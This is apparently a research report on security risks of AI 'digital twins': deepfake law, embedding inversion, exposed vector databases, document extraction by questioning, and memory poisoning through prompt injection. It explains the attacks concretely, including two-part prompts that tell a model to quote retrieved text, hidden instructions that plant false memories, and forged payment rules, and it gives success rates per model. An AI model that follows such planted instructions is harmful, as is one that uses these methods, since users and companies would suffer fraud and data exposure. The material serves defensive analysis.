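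Training programs can write notes into an adapter file about how it was trained. Wagner and Cetinic extracted these notes from the most popular models on Civitai, and many included words from the captions of the training pictures. A company that gives staff copies of a twin's adapter should check what its training software writes into the file and delete anything that describes the subject's correspondence.

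### Voices and written style

There is much less evidence about voice models. During Joe Biden's presidency, 404 Media reported that Hugging Face had removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's president, Xi Jinping, but still hosted models that imitated Biden's. A co-founder of Hugging Face defended the removal partly by citing the site's ban on impersonation without consent. The report shows that people share voice models of named individuals and that the site enforced its rules unevenly, but not how many such models exist or how often people download them.

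Neither of the two large studies covered adapters that make a language model write like a named person. Anyone with enough of another person's messages could use WeClone to train such an adapter and then upload it, but it is unknown how many people have done so.

### What the law forbids

Lawmakers have mostly targeted fake pictures and recordings. It matters whether a law also covers the model that makes them, because after one fake image is removed, the person who made it can use the model to produce another in seconds.

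| Law | Stage | Covers fake images and voices | Covers the model file | Covers text in someone's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, NO FAKES Act | Blocked in the Senate, 30 September 2026 | Yes, if made public | Yes, if made public | No |
| Denmark, likeness bill | Introduced 8 October 2026 | Yes, if shared | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Cyprus, copyright amendment | Adopted March 2026 | Yes | Apparently not | Apparently not |

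The American bill, the Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, goes furthest. It would let people sue anyone who, without permission, makes public a "digital replica" of them, meaning a highly realistic computer-generated version of their voice or appearance. They could also sue anyone who offers the public a product "primarily designed" to produce such replicas of a specific person. An adapter with an actress's name in its title seems to fit that description. The bill would not apply to someone who trains an adapter and keeps it at home, because it covers only what people make available.

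Under the bill, a website would generally be liable only after receiving notice of a particular file, which it would then have to remove as soon as practicable. The person depicted would first have to find the file, which is difficult when it has a name like "Test model". For fake videos, sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads with the same digital fingerprint, such as a hash. The bill does not extend that duty to models, so the person would have to send a new notice each time somebody reposted the file.

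The bill would also affect companies that give a twin its subject's voice. A living person could license their voice or appearance for at most ten years, in a signed document that describes the intended uses. So the pump company could not rely on a vague clause in the finance director's employment contract to keep her cloned voice indefinitely.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz then blocked it on the Senate floor, Raw Story reported (*Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

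Denmark has taken longer than it planned to regulate imitations of people. An earlier draft of its law was meant to take effect in July 2026. The draft required consent before anyone made an imitation of a person available, and its protection lasted until 50 years after the person's death, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). It excluded satire and parody, unless the imitation was misinformation that could seriously endanger others (European Commission's IP Helpdesk, 2026).

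Instead, the government introduced a bill in October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). It still needed parliament's approval when The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) appeared. These accounts describe a ban on sharing imitations of someone's appearance or voice. A court might treat an adapter as an imitation, but that would stretch the usual meaning of the word, because an adapter is a file of numbers that nobody can look at or listen to.

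Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* describes a new right in Cypriot law against imitations of a person's physical characteristics through "deepfake products". The term refers to the AI Act's definition of a deepfake, which covers only content, so the law does not seem to cover the model that generates it.

None of the three would help the finance director if somebody published an adapter that writes like her. In Europe, the right to erasure may be more useful, because the adapter probably counts as her personal data. She could demand that a website delete it, but she would have to know who held a copy.

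### What carries over to a text twin

The impossibility of recall carries over fully, since it makes no difference whether a copied file helps a model produce pictures or sentences.

The image files are evidence for the unauthorised cloning that Gelfand and colleagues predicted, because strangers generally trained them on pictures of the people concerned. Nobody had to steal a finished model from its owner, so the files provide almost no evidence about how likely theft is. They only indirectly support the claim that theft is the main risk of fine-tuning.

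Cloning someone's writing is also harder than cloning their face. Twenty photographs of an actress are easy to find, but the smallest training set that Shi and colleagues tried had 500 examples of a person's messages, and the finance director's email is private. Unauthorised text twins are more likely to imitate people who publish a lot, such as columnists and podcasters, or people whose mailboxes have leaked.

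Demand also differs, because many people wanted the celebrity models that volunteers archived, while hardly anyone would want a model of a finance director at a pump manufacturer. But a fraudster needs only one copy and has good reason to keep it private, so the company might have no listing to report. If someone did publish her adapter under a generic name, it would be harder to identify than an image model, which produces a recognisable face in its first picture. Somebody who knows her would have to question the twin and notice the resemblance.

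A leaked text adapter could also reveal more than a model trained on publicity photographs, which discloses little that was not already public. An adapter trained on private correspondence may reproduce parts of it.

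## Recovering a person's documents from stolen embeddings

An adapter may reproduce parts of its subject's correspondence, but a vector store usually contains the correspondence itself, because the text has to go into the twin's prompt. Anyone who copies the finance director's store can therefore read her mail.

Embeddings pose a separate risk when they leak without the text they encode. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) explains that a company can keep its documents and send only the embeddings to a hosted search service. The service returns the ID of the best match, and the company looks up the text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) notes that other organisations may store only embeddings to comply with rules on keeping less data. Both practices rely on the assumption that nobody can turn embeddings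 back into text, a process called embedding inversion.

Embeddings are easy to carry away. If the finance director's store has 100,000 passages, and each embedding has 1,536 numbers of four bytes, the embeddings take up

100,000 × 1,536 × 4 = 614,400,000 bytes,

or about 614 MB. A thief could download them in under a minute over a 100-megabit connection. At 500 characters per passage, the text itself would take up only about 50 MB. An embedding can thus be much larger than the passage it represents, which makes it less surprising that much of the wording survives.

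### Guessing a text and correcting the guess

Morris and colleagues' program, Vec2Text, works by trial and error. The attacker must be able to use the embedding model that produced the stolen embedding. If e is the stolen embedding and φ(x) is the embedding of a text x, the attacker wants the text that maximises

cos(φ(x), e)

Because there are too many possible texts to try them all, Vec2Text uses one trained model to make a first guess from the stolen embedding e and another to correct it. The second model receives the guess, the guess's embedding, e and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a new guess. The program then embeds the new guess and repeats the correction step.

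Suppose the stolen embedding is (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), from the finance director's email about Norvik's 30-day terms. The first guess, "We pay suppliers every month", has the embedding (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) and a similarity of 0.90 to the stolen one. The correcting model has learned from millions of examples which changes in wording correspond to the difference between two such embeddings. It produces "Norvik gets paid after 30 days", which has the embedding (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) and a similarity of 0.99. A similarity of exactly 1 would almost certainly mean the guess was right.

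The researchers trained Vec2Text on five million Wikipedia passages and tested it on passages of 32 tokens, or about 25 words. On embeddings from GTR-base, an openly available model, it recovered 92% of the passages exactly after 50 rounds of correction while pursuing several candidate texts at once. With a single candidate, it recovered 41%. On embeddings from OpenAI's ada-002, its best result was 61%, which fell to 8% for passages of about 60 words. Exact recovery is therefore much less likely for long passages.

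A reconstruction can expose private details even when it isn't exact. Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on the first 32 word pieces of clinical notes in which other researchers had placed invented names. It recovered only 26% of these texts exactly but got the patient's full name right in 89%. In one failure, it produced "Rhona Arpson" instead of "Rhona Arntson".

### Stores from an unknown model

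Vec2Text fails if the attacker does not know which model made the embeddings. Two models turn the same sentence into unrelated lists of numbers, even when the lists are the same length. But the relationships between texts are similar in both models. For example, two emails about late payment will be close together in either model and far from an email about lunch.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method for translating one model's embeddings into another's without examples of the same text in both models. The translator is trained to meet three main conditions. A second network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones. Translating an embedding to the other model and back should return the original. Translation should also preserve the distances between the embeddings of different texts.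 An attacker can then run an inversion program on the translated embeddings.

The thief needs many embeddings but no access to the model that made them. Jha and colleagues measured how often a translated embedding was closer to the right text's embedding than to any of the other 8,191 in a batch. With a million embeddings from the unknown model, one translator's success rate was 92%. The rate was 81% with 50,000 embeddings and 1% with 10,000. The finance director's 100,000 passages would be enough by this measure.

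The researchers then inverted translated embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, the energy company whose internal mail is public. For the best pair of models, the output revealed information about 80% of the emails, as judged by a language model. The output was rough, however, and an email to John about "trades for 3/1/02" came back as "future transactions may await John G". The test also gave the attacker an advantage, because the translator had trained on a million of the "unknown" model's embeddings of encyclopaedia passages and search questions. A thief who had only a store of embedded business mail would have to train the translator on that.

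A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), replaces the translator with a simpler linear one. A thief may not need a translator at all, because many builders use one of a few popular embedding models, and the length of the stolen embeddings narrows down the candidates. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) identified a system's embedding model just by asking questions and comparing which documents came back. Their attack assumes that the documents are public, so it would not work on a private twin without changes.

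### Stronger attacks in 2026

Three studies from 2026 tested newer embedding models or reduced what the attacker needs. Elaasar and Lopes retrained Vec2Text for current commercial models. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no training. An ordinary language model proposes words, and the attacker checks them against the stolen embedding as the text grows. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a method that fills in all the words together over eight steps, without embedding any guesses.

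| Study | What the attacker needs | Length of text | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaasar and Lopes | The embedding model, and 8.8 million passages for training | 60–80 characters | 47.4% of health-related instructions recovered exactly, and 24.5% of general ones |
| Kim and colleagues | The embedding model, and about 2,180 queries for each text | Up to 32 word pieces | About 44 out of 100 for overlap in words |
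| Xiao | The embedding model during training only, and 2 million texts | 32 word pieces | 81.3% of word pieces correct |

Elaasar and Lopes's figures for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because they allowed only five rounds of correction and pursued one candidate at a time. In the 2023 experiments on ada-002, pursuing several candidates raised exact recovery from 15% to 61%. However, Elaasar and Lopes's health-related instructions often began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to guess. The researchers did not measure how often they correctly recovered names or numbers, which matter most in a finance director's mail.

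Kim and colleagues' method recovers the subject of a text better than its wording. For a passage introducing BACnet, a building automation protocol, it produced a different sentence that correctly named BACnet and its purpose. Their comparison understates Vec2Text's performance because they trained it on only 1,000 examples instead of millions.

Running their attack on all 100,000 of the finance director's passages would take 218 million queries, containing about 1.4 billion word pieces. This would cost about $140 at the price Morris and colleagues quoted for OpenAI's embeddings in 2023. The provider might notice so many queries, but a thief could send far fewer by first searching the store as the twin does. For example, the thief could embed the phrase "planned redundancies" and invert only the closest matches.

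### The people who wrote to the subject

The finance director's store also reveals information about people who did not agree to her having a twin, even if she did. It contains what suppliers told her about their debts, what job applicants asked to be paid and why a colleague took sick leave. The twin in the Personal Imitation Game drew on conversations with 2,949 people.

A routine email can contain a lot of personal data. In an example from *RAGLeak* (2026), a user asked a system built on Enron emails for the dates of a golf tournament. The email it retrieved also contained several email addresses, a postal address, and telephone, fax and mobile numbers. The attack exposed nearly all of this, but it relied on a language model that had been tampered with to leak retrieved text.

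A thief can learn some private facts from embeddings without reconstructing a sentence. Jha and colleagues compared translated embeddings of patient records with embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions. A correct description was among the ten closest for 9% to 90% of the records, depending on the pair of models. A thief could search stolen embeddings for a supplier's illness in the same way.

### Databases left open on the internet

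Thieves can sometimes steal embeddings without breaking in, because some vector databases require no login. The security company UpGuard surveyed 406 such databases running Chroma, a popular open-source vector store. Judging by their internet addresses, they were mostly in the United States and Europe. UpGuard found that most were in rudimentary use, though one held up to 4,000 separate collections.

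Trend Micro searched the internet for exposed Chroma and Weaviate databases in November 2024 because it feared hurried developers would leave them open. Its TrendAI researchers found 2,500 exposed Chroma servers between September and December 2025, according to FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed*. That figure does not show growth since UpGuard's survey, because a server can be reachable from the internet and still require a password. The counts also do not show how many databases held private correspondence.

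A password does not help if the software has a flaw that bypasses it. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* warned of a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on exposed Chroma servers without logging in. The setup page of AnythingLLM, a program for building retrieval systems, gave the key to its vector database to anyone who asked, according to PointGuard AI's *AnythingLLM Exposes Vector Database API Key to Unauthenticated Users*. PointGuard AI knew of no confirmed attacks. A company can avoid much of this risk by keeping the database on an internal network, without reducing search quality.

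### What the defences cost

Adding random noise to embeddings looked like a promising defense in 2023. When Morris and colleagues added a small amount, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to every number, search quality fell by about 2%, while the score for reconstructed text fell to 13% of its previous level. More noise also badly damaged search.

Adding noise to embeddings is now a much weaker defence. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a network to remove most of the noise before inversion, without using any clean embeddings. The attacker must know what kind of noise the owner added and how much, but can estimate the amount by embedding the same text ten times, because the noise differs each time. For texts of up to 32 word pieces, ordinary Vec2Text scored 63 out of 100 on clean embeddings and 13 on noisy ones. Denoising raised the score on noisy embeddings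 to 49.

Multiplying every embedding by a secret number gives even less protection. It changes each embedding's length but not its direction, so the attacker can undo it by rescaling the embedding to a standard length, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out.

Access control for each passage protects against users who should see only part of a store. The simplest version labels every passage with the people who may read it, then removes the passages a user may not read before the search ranks the others. This filtering need not worsen the results for permitted passages. Access control does not protect against a thief who copies the whole database.

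A newer approach builds the permissions into the embeddings. In its general form, each group of documents has a secret rotation, which changes the numbers but preserves the similarities within the group. Each group also has its own label, a list of numbers of length 1 at right angles to every other group's label. The server rotates each embedding, attaches the label multiplied by M, and does the same to queries. If q and d are the original embeddings of a query and a document in the same group, both of length 1, their score before rescaling is

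q · d + M²

A permitted document scores at least M² − 1. For a document in another group, the labels add nothing and the score is at most 1. If M² is greater than 2, every permitted document therefore ranks above every forbidden one.

Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, tested published versions of this approach with three embedding models. These versions preserved search quality and kept the groups well separated. But a user who obtained a few hundred original embeddings along with their protected versions could work out the transformation and recover the other originals. Nouyep and colleagues assumed that the user got these pairs by colluding with the database provider. The method therefore separates honest users better than it protects a stolen store.

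Encrypting the disk does not reduce search quality but, as with an adapter, does not protect the data while the software is using it. Other schemes allow searches on protected embeddings. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems. In one of those studies, encryption that roughly preserves distances between embeddings reduced Vec2Text's score from 83 to 12 out of 100. Nouyep and colleagues tested a scheme of this type, and an attacker with enough pairs defeated it too. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read, avoids that weakness but needs much more computing.

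Keeping less data protects against every kind of theft, though it can make the twin less useful. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which replacing names and other identifying details made the search miss up to 35% more of the relevant documents. Removing supplier names from the finance director's data would make Norvik's terms hard to find. Deleting old mail may do less harm, since messages more than about eight years old did not improve Guo and colleagues' twin.

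However, deleting an embedding may not remove it from the store, because many vector databases only mark it as deleted and leave it in the search index until someone rebuilds the index. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) showed that an attacker could still partly reconstruct the text. Its remedy is to encrypt each user's embeddings with a separate key and destroy the key when the user asks for deletion, which reduced one measure of recovered text from 0.207 to zero. If a former supplier wants his messages erased, the pump company should ask its database vendor when deletion actually takes effect.

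Inversion is still imperfect on long passages, but attacks have improved quickly, and an attacker can keep stolen embeddings until better ones are available. Morris and colleagues sensibly advise protecting embeddings as carefully as the original text.

### Extracting documents by questioning

None of these protections stops a twin from answering questions about its documents, which is what its owner built it to do.

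Attackers who want whole documents often write questions in two parts, as *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes. One part steers the search towards certain documents, and the other tells the model to repeat the text it receives. For example, an attacker might ask about "bonus negotiations with the sales director" and add an instruction to quote all background material in full. The attacker varies the topic to collect more of the document store. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) automated this by estimating which topics a store covers and using the estimate to choose new questions.

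A builder can block answers that copy the stored text, but this does not keep the facts secret. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocked answers repeating runs of eight words from a document, and it eliminated longer verbatim copying. An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system running Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. The finance director's twin might likewise refuse to quote an email about redundancies but confirm, one question at a time, the department, the number of people and the date.

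Filters that look for suspicious questions also miss some attacks. One that Liu and colleagues describe blocked extraction attempts in English but leaked some information in 7.5% of cases in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili. Another defence retrieves only documents whose embeddings are close enough to the question. In the study Liu and colleagues cite, it reduced copying but also lowered an answer-quality score from 0.39 to 0.13.

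Checking the questioner's permissions before the search is safer, because the model cannot reveal a document it never receives. The twin must apply the permissions of the person asking, not those of its subject, who can read everything in her own mailbox. A strict rule would let colleagues draw only on emails they had sent or received. This would protect the salary negotiations but also prevent a new accounts clerk from learning Norvik's terms. The company could put such routine information in a separate collection that everyone in accounts may search, provided somebody checks what goes into it.

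## Planting false memories in an assistant

An attacker can plant a false document in a shared collection of routine documents, without breaking in if the software copies incoming email into the collection. If the assistant keeps a memory, the attacker can target that too, because a note the assistant makes about one malicious email can affect its answers long after somebody deletes the email. Gelfand and colleagues named poisoning as the main risk for retrieval twins, but the relevant experiments used ordinary assistants and agents, not twins.

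### A false payment rule in a vector store

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early study of such attacks, set two conditions for a planted text. It must rank high enough for the target question that the software retrieves it, and it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

In symbols, let q be the question, p the planted text and φ(x) the embedding of a text x. If the software retrieves the k closest texts, the retrieval condition for a single planted text is

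cos(φ(q), φ(p)) > s

where s is the similarity between the question and the k-th closest genuine text. Let R be the texts that the software then retrieves, including p, and let G(q, R) be the model's answer. If a is the answer the attacker wants, the generation condition is

G(q, R) = a

Suppose a clerk asks the finance director's twin whether a €60,000 invoice from Norvik needs a second signature. The question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0.0). An attacker has planted a message, apparently from the finance director, that raises the limit for a single signature to €100,000.

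| Stored text | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| False message: the limit is now €100,000 | (0.6, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.99 |
| Genuine memo: payments above €50,000 need two signatures | (0.3, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.93 |
| Genuine email: Norvik's 30-day terms | (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.87 |

If the software retrieves two texts, s is 0.87 and the false message easily meets the retrieval condition. But the software also retrieves the genuine memo, so the prompt contains both limits. The model might answer with the false limit because that message looks more recent, answer with the memo's limit, or tell the clerk that the two conflict. The attacker can improve the odds by planting more false messages. Five could fill a prompt that has room for five texts, leaving no room for the memo.

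*PoisonedRAG* planted five texts for each target question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The large number of genuine texts offered little protection because a planted text competes only with those closest to its question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that worked with a single planted text per question.

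The attacker has to guess roughly what people will ask, which is easy for payments, and get the text into the store. An outsider would struggle to do that if the company loaded the store once from the finance director's sent mail, but if the store takes in her inbox every night, anyone who has her address can add text to it.

### Written, retrieved and acted on

When an assistant writes its own memory, the attacker must first get it to write the false note. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested how often this works and what happens afterwards. Their attacker controls only something the assistant reads for its user, such as a document, web page or email, and hides instructions there that lead the assistant to store an invented fact or preference as if it had come from the user.

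Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for instructions hidden in such material. Their effect normally ends with the conversation, but a stored memory can go unused for weeks until the user raises a related subject.

The researchers found wording that worked by having one language model propose hidden instructions and another explain why they failed, over many rounds. This produced a template that an attacker could reuse with different documents and false memories. The attacker could also reword the memory so that its embedding was closer to those of the questions the user would probably ask.

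The researchers tried 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. In 500, the memory was meant to change what the assistant said, and in the other 200, what an agent did, such as which tools it used. The table gives the success rates when the model managed its own memory and the later conversation was on a related subject. Each rate counts only the cases that had passed the previous stage.

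| Model | Answers: written | Answers: retrieved | Answers: acted on | Actions: written | Actions: retrieved | Actions: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
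| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about how it should answer, later retrieved 92% of those it had stored, and followed 54% of those it retrieved. Multiplying these rates gives about 50%, so about half of the attempts would have succeeded. The researchers' estimates for all three stages combined range from 41% to 74% for answers and from 3% to 66% for actions, depending on the model. The study's most prominent figure for actions, 60% to 89%, covers only the last stage, so it overstates the danger from a single malicious document.

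In unrelated conversations, the whole attack succeeded at most 1% of the time for answers and 5% for actions. A false memory about Norvik's bank account would therefore rarely affect the reply when somebody asks about the holiday rota. Some assistants, including ChatGPT according to the researchers, put every stored memory into the prompt. This removes the retrieval stage, but the model can still ignore an irrelevant memory.

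The software around the model also affects how many false memories are stored. When a separate program read the conversation and decided what to remember, it stored 75% of the false memories about answers for GPT-5.5, down from 99.8%, and 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, down from 64%. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer of them when the researchers gave it Claude-style or Gemini-style instructions and memory tools.

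The researchers tried 25 attacks by hand on public websites to check whether real products had the same weakness. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases. These attacks had already succeeded in the main experiment, so the result can't be used to estimate how often a new one would work. Pulipaka and colleagues also cite reports by Microsoft and the security company Palo Alto Networks that malicious web pages and planted product recommendations corrupted assistants' memories.

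### Different attackers and different memories

Results vary widely across four other 2026 studies: *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and colleagues), *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra), *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues) and *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues). Much of the variation comes from differences in what the attacker can do and how the memory works.

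| Study | Attacker's access | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MemPoison* | Can chat with an agent whose users share a memory, or plant text that it reads. A trigger phrase must appear in a later question | Three systems that select and rewrite what they store, each with 2,000 genuine entries | The agent gave the false answer to 77–95% of questions with the trigger |
| Torres and colleagues | Can send an email or calendar invitation | Five systems, each with a simulated working week | The agents stored about 98% of the false memories, and about 60% took effect |
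| Dash and colleagues | Can place text in web pages, files or messages that the agent reads | Two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with their default settings | OpenClaw stored 34% and acted on 17% of those. Hermes stored 67% and acted on 65% of those |
| Yang and colleagues | Can add text to the result of one tool call | Five systems, with about 50 earlier conversations in the hardest test | In that test, the attack affected 0–5% of later tasks and 0–45% of runs |

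The agents that Torres and colleagues tested are the closest to a finance director's assistant, because they read the user's inbox without waiting for a request and can send mail. In one scenario, an attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address and, when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, sends the message to the attacker. A false change to Norvik's bank account would be ordinary invoice fraud, except that the fraudster would be deceiving the agent instead of a clerk.

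ExpeL, which stores records of past tasks, was the least vulnerable of the five systems. Its agents treated these records as examples rather than facts, and the false memories took effect in 28% to 63% of tests, depending on the model.

Dash and colleagues ran OpenClaw and the open-source agent Hermes on the same language model. Averaged over the kinds of attack that each agent faced, about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw succeeded at both stages, compared with 43% on Hermes. The difference was largest for invented facts that contained no instruction, of which OpenClaw stored 8% and Hermes 65%. Because both agents used the same model, the gap comes from their design. Hermes stores information more freely than OpenClaw and puts its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it.

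The choice of language model can matter just as much. In *MemPoison*, the attack on Hermes succeeded every time with some models, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. But when other software wrote the memories and Claude only answered from them, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 likewise stored few false memories but acted on most of those it retrieved. A cautious model therefore gives more protection when it selects which memories to store than when it reads memories it did not select.

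### Competition from genuine memories

An agent easily retrieves a false memory when its memory store holds little else. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the store also holds genuine entries. Their agent looked up hospital records, and all its users shared one memory. The attacker, an ordinary user, told the agent that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number.

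With an empty memory, the agent later used the wrong patient's data in 62% of tests with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers put six genuine entries in the memory, two of them about the patient concerned, the attack's success rate fell to 7% with GPT-4o-mini and zero with Llama. With GPT-4o-mini, the genuine entries mostly pushed the false ones out of the search results. Llama still accepted nearly all the false entries but followed the genuine examples. Retrieving ten memories instead of three let more false ones through, and the success rate rose to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama.

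This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the experiment used one question about one pair of patients, and both models were small and fairly old. The agent also searched by spelling instead of meaning. The false entries contained both patients' numbers, but the question contained only one, so genuine entries about that patient were closer to it in spelling.

Genuine entries are less likely to outrank a false memory if the attacker can tune its embedding. The method in *MemPoison* searches for a short trigger phrase that gives every text containing it a similar embedding, far from those of ordinary texts. The false memory then ranks above the genuine ones when a question contains the phrase, and stays out of the results otherwise. With up to 7,000 genuine entries in memory, the software still retrieved the false one for more than 95% of questions containing the phrase.

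The trigger also looks like a name, because software that rewrites memories tends to keep names unchanged. A linking sentence connects the trigger to the false claim so that the software stores them together. An older attack without these features succeeded 72% of the time against a personal assistant with a plain vector store, but only 2% of the time when Mem0, a popular memory program, selected what to store.

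This attack is less practical because somebody has to bring the trigger into a later conversation. An attacker might hide the trigger in a document that the user will ask about. Against the pump company, they might try an invoice reference as the trigger, since a clerk would copy it into a question about payment.

Yang and colleagues tested attacks that needed no trigger and followed each one over a long series of tasks. When the memory started empty and all the tasks were of one kind, such as banking, their best attacks affected 9% to 46% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. In the hardest test, where the agent started with about 50 genuine conversations in memory and worked on four kinds of task, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks.

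However, a series could include dozens of tasks, and the attack worked at least once in 45% of series with the most vulnerable system. A fraudster who needs only one diverted payment would care more about that figure. In this test, the attack never worked on Letta, another system, although Letta had been among the most vulnerable when its memory started empty.

### Whether tool orchestration protects a twin

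Most of the agents in these experiments are built like tool-using twins, and they learn by keeping notes. A false note can change their behaviour without changing any weights. This counts against Gelfand and colleagues' view that tool-using twins are less open to poisoning because they rely on tools rather than learning.

The claim is plausible only for a tool-using twin that keeps no memory, and text that twin reads during the current task could still mislead it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, before they optimised the attack, the planted text changed the agent's behaviour in 21% to 25% of the tasks in which the text first appeared. It also affected 8% to 21% of later tasks, where it could influence the agent only through memory. A twin without memory would avoid those later effects unless it reread the same forged email in the finance director's inbox.

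A tool-using twin with a memory could be more exposed than a retrieval twin. The company can limit a retrieval twin's store to the imitated person's sent mail, whereas an agent may write memories from anything that strangers send. The agent can also act on a false payment rule itself, while a retrieval twin can only give a clerk bad advice. But a retrieval twin that takes in the whole inbox stores every forged email automatically, while an agent like OpenClaw ignores many of them. None of these experiments tested the same attacker against both builds, so they refute the general claim without showing that the opposite is true.

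### Filtering what the assistant reads

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences by whether they act before the agent stores a memory, when it retrieves one, or just before a memory affects a decision. The simplest defence before storage is to tell the model not to form memories from outside documents. When Pulipaka and colleagues used instructions refined by software, GPT-5.5 stored 1.2% of the false memories about answers, down from 99.8%, and Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2%, down from 95%. When they redesigned the attack to get around these instructions, the shares rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi K2.6.

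Marking outside text as untrusted, with a strict reminder, protected those two models better. Both stored less than 5% of the false memories, even from the redesigned attack, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored 67%. With the refined instructions, the models still saved what users directly asked them to remember. That test does not show whether they would still learn useful information from a genuine supplier's email.

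Another option is to scan incoming text for attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four programs designed to detect prompt injection. The best caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, while another caught only 23% and flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The best program caught 84% of the obvious attacks, such as those containing an explicit command, but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records of past tasks.

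Politeness made an even larger difference in Torres and colleagues' tests. A scanner based on ChatGPT caught 85% of the emails that gave orders and 6% of those that made polite requests or stated false facts. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a filter that caught 83% of ordinary hidden instructions blocked none of 360 false memories.

Scanners can do well when an attack has to include instructions. One that Pulipaka and colleagues tried located the hidden instructions very accurately. But no scanner can tell from the wording alone whether a sentence gives Norvik's real account number or a false one.

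Filtering out unusual wording has a bigger drawback. In *MemPoison*, the strictest filter reduced the attack's success rate to 40%, but it also discarded genuine memories. The agent then answered 71% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 86% under the loosest filter. When another model paraphrased both the memories and the questions, the attack still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time.

### Approval before storage

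A second model can examine each proposed memory and decide whether to keep it. The strictest version Torres and colleagues tested uses a seven-point checklist that includes who supplied the information, whether it contradicts existing memories and whether it could redirect messages or leak data. Another model then looks for signs that an attacker has manipulated the model that applied the checklist.

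This policy let through an average of about 15% of the false memories with three of the four language models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model. The researchers then added a check on each memory at retrieval. Together, the two checks reduced the attack's overall success rate to below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. On the memory system that the researchers report in most detail, the agent's score for answer quality typically fell by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale.

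These are good results with little downside, but the attackers did not know about the defence. Kimi's results with the refined instructions show how much protection can be lost when an attacker adapts. The researchers also measured usefulness on a simulated working week, which may not include the unusual but legitimate messages that a strict policy would reject.

Scoring memories for trust can be too strict or too lenient. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave each proposed memory a score based on several checks. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent could not be poisoned but also remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 memories, all with a perfect score, and 54 of them were malicious. A low rate of successful attacks is therefore not enough to judge a defence because, as *Utility Under Attack* points out, the memory may have resisted the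 attack or may have become useless.

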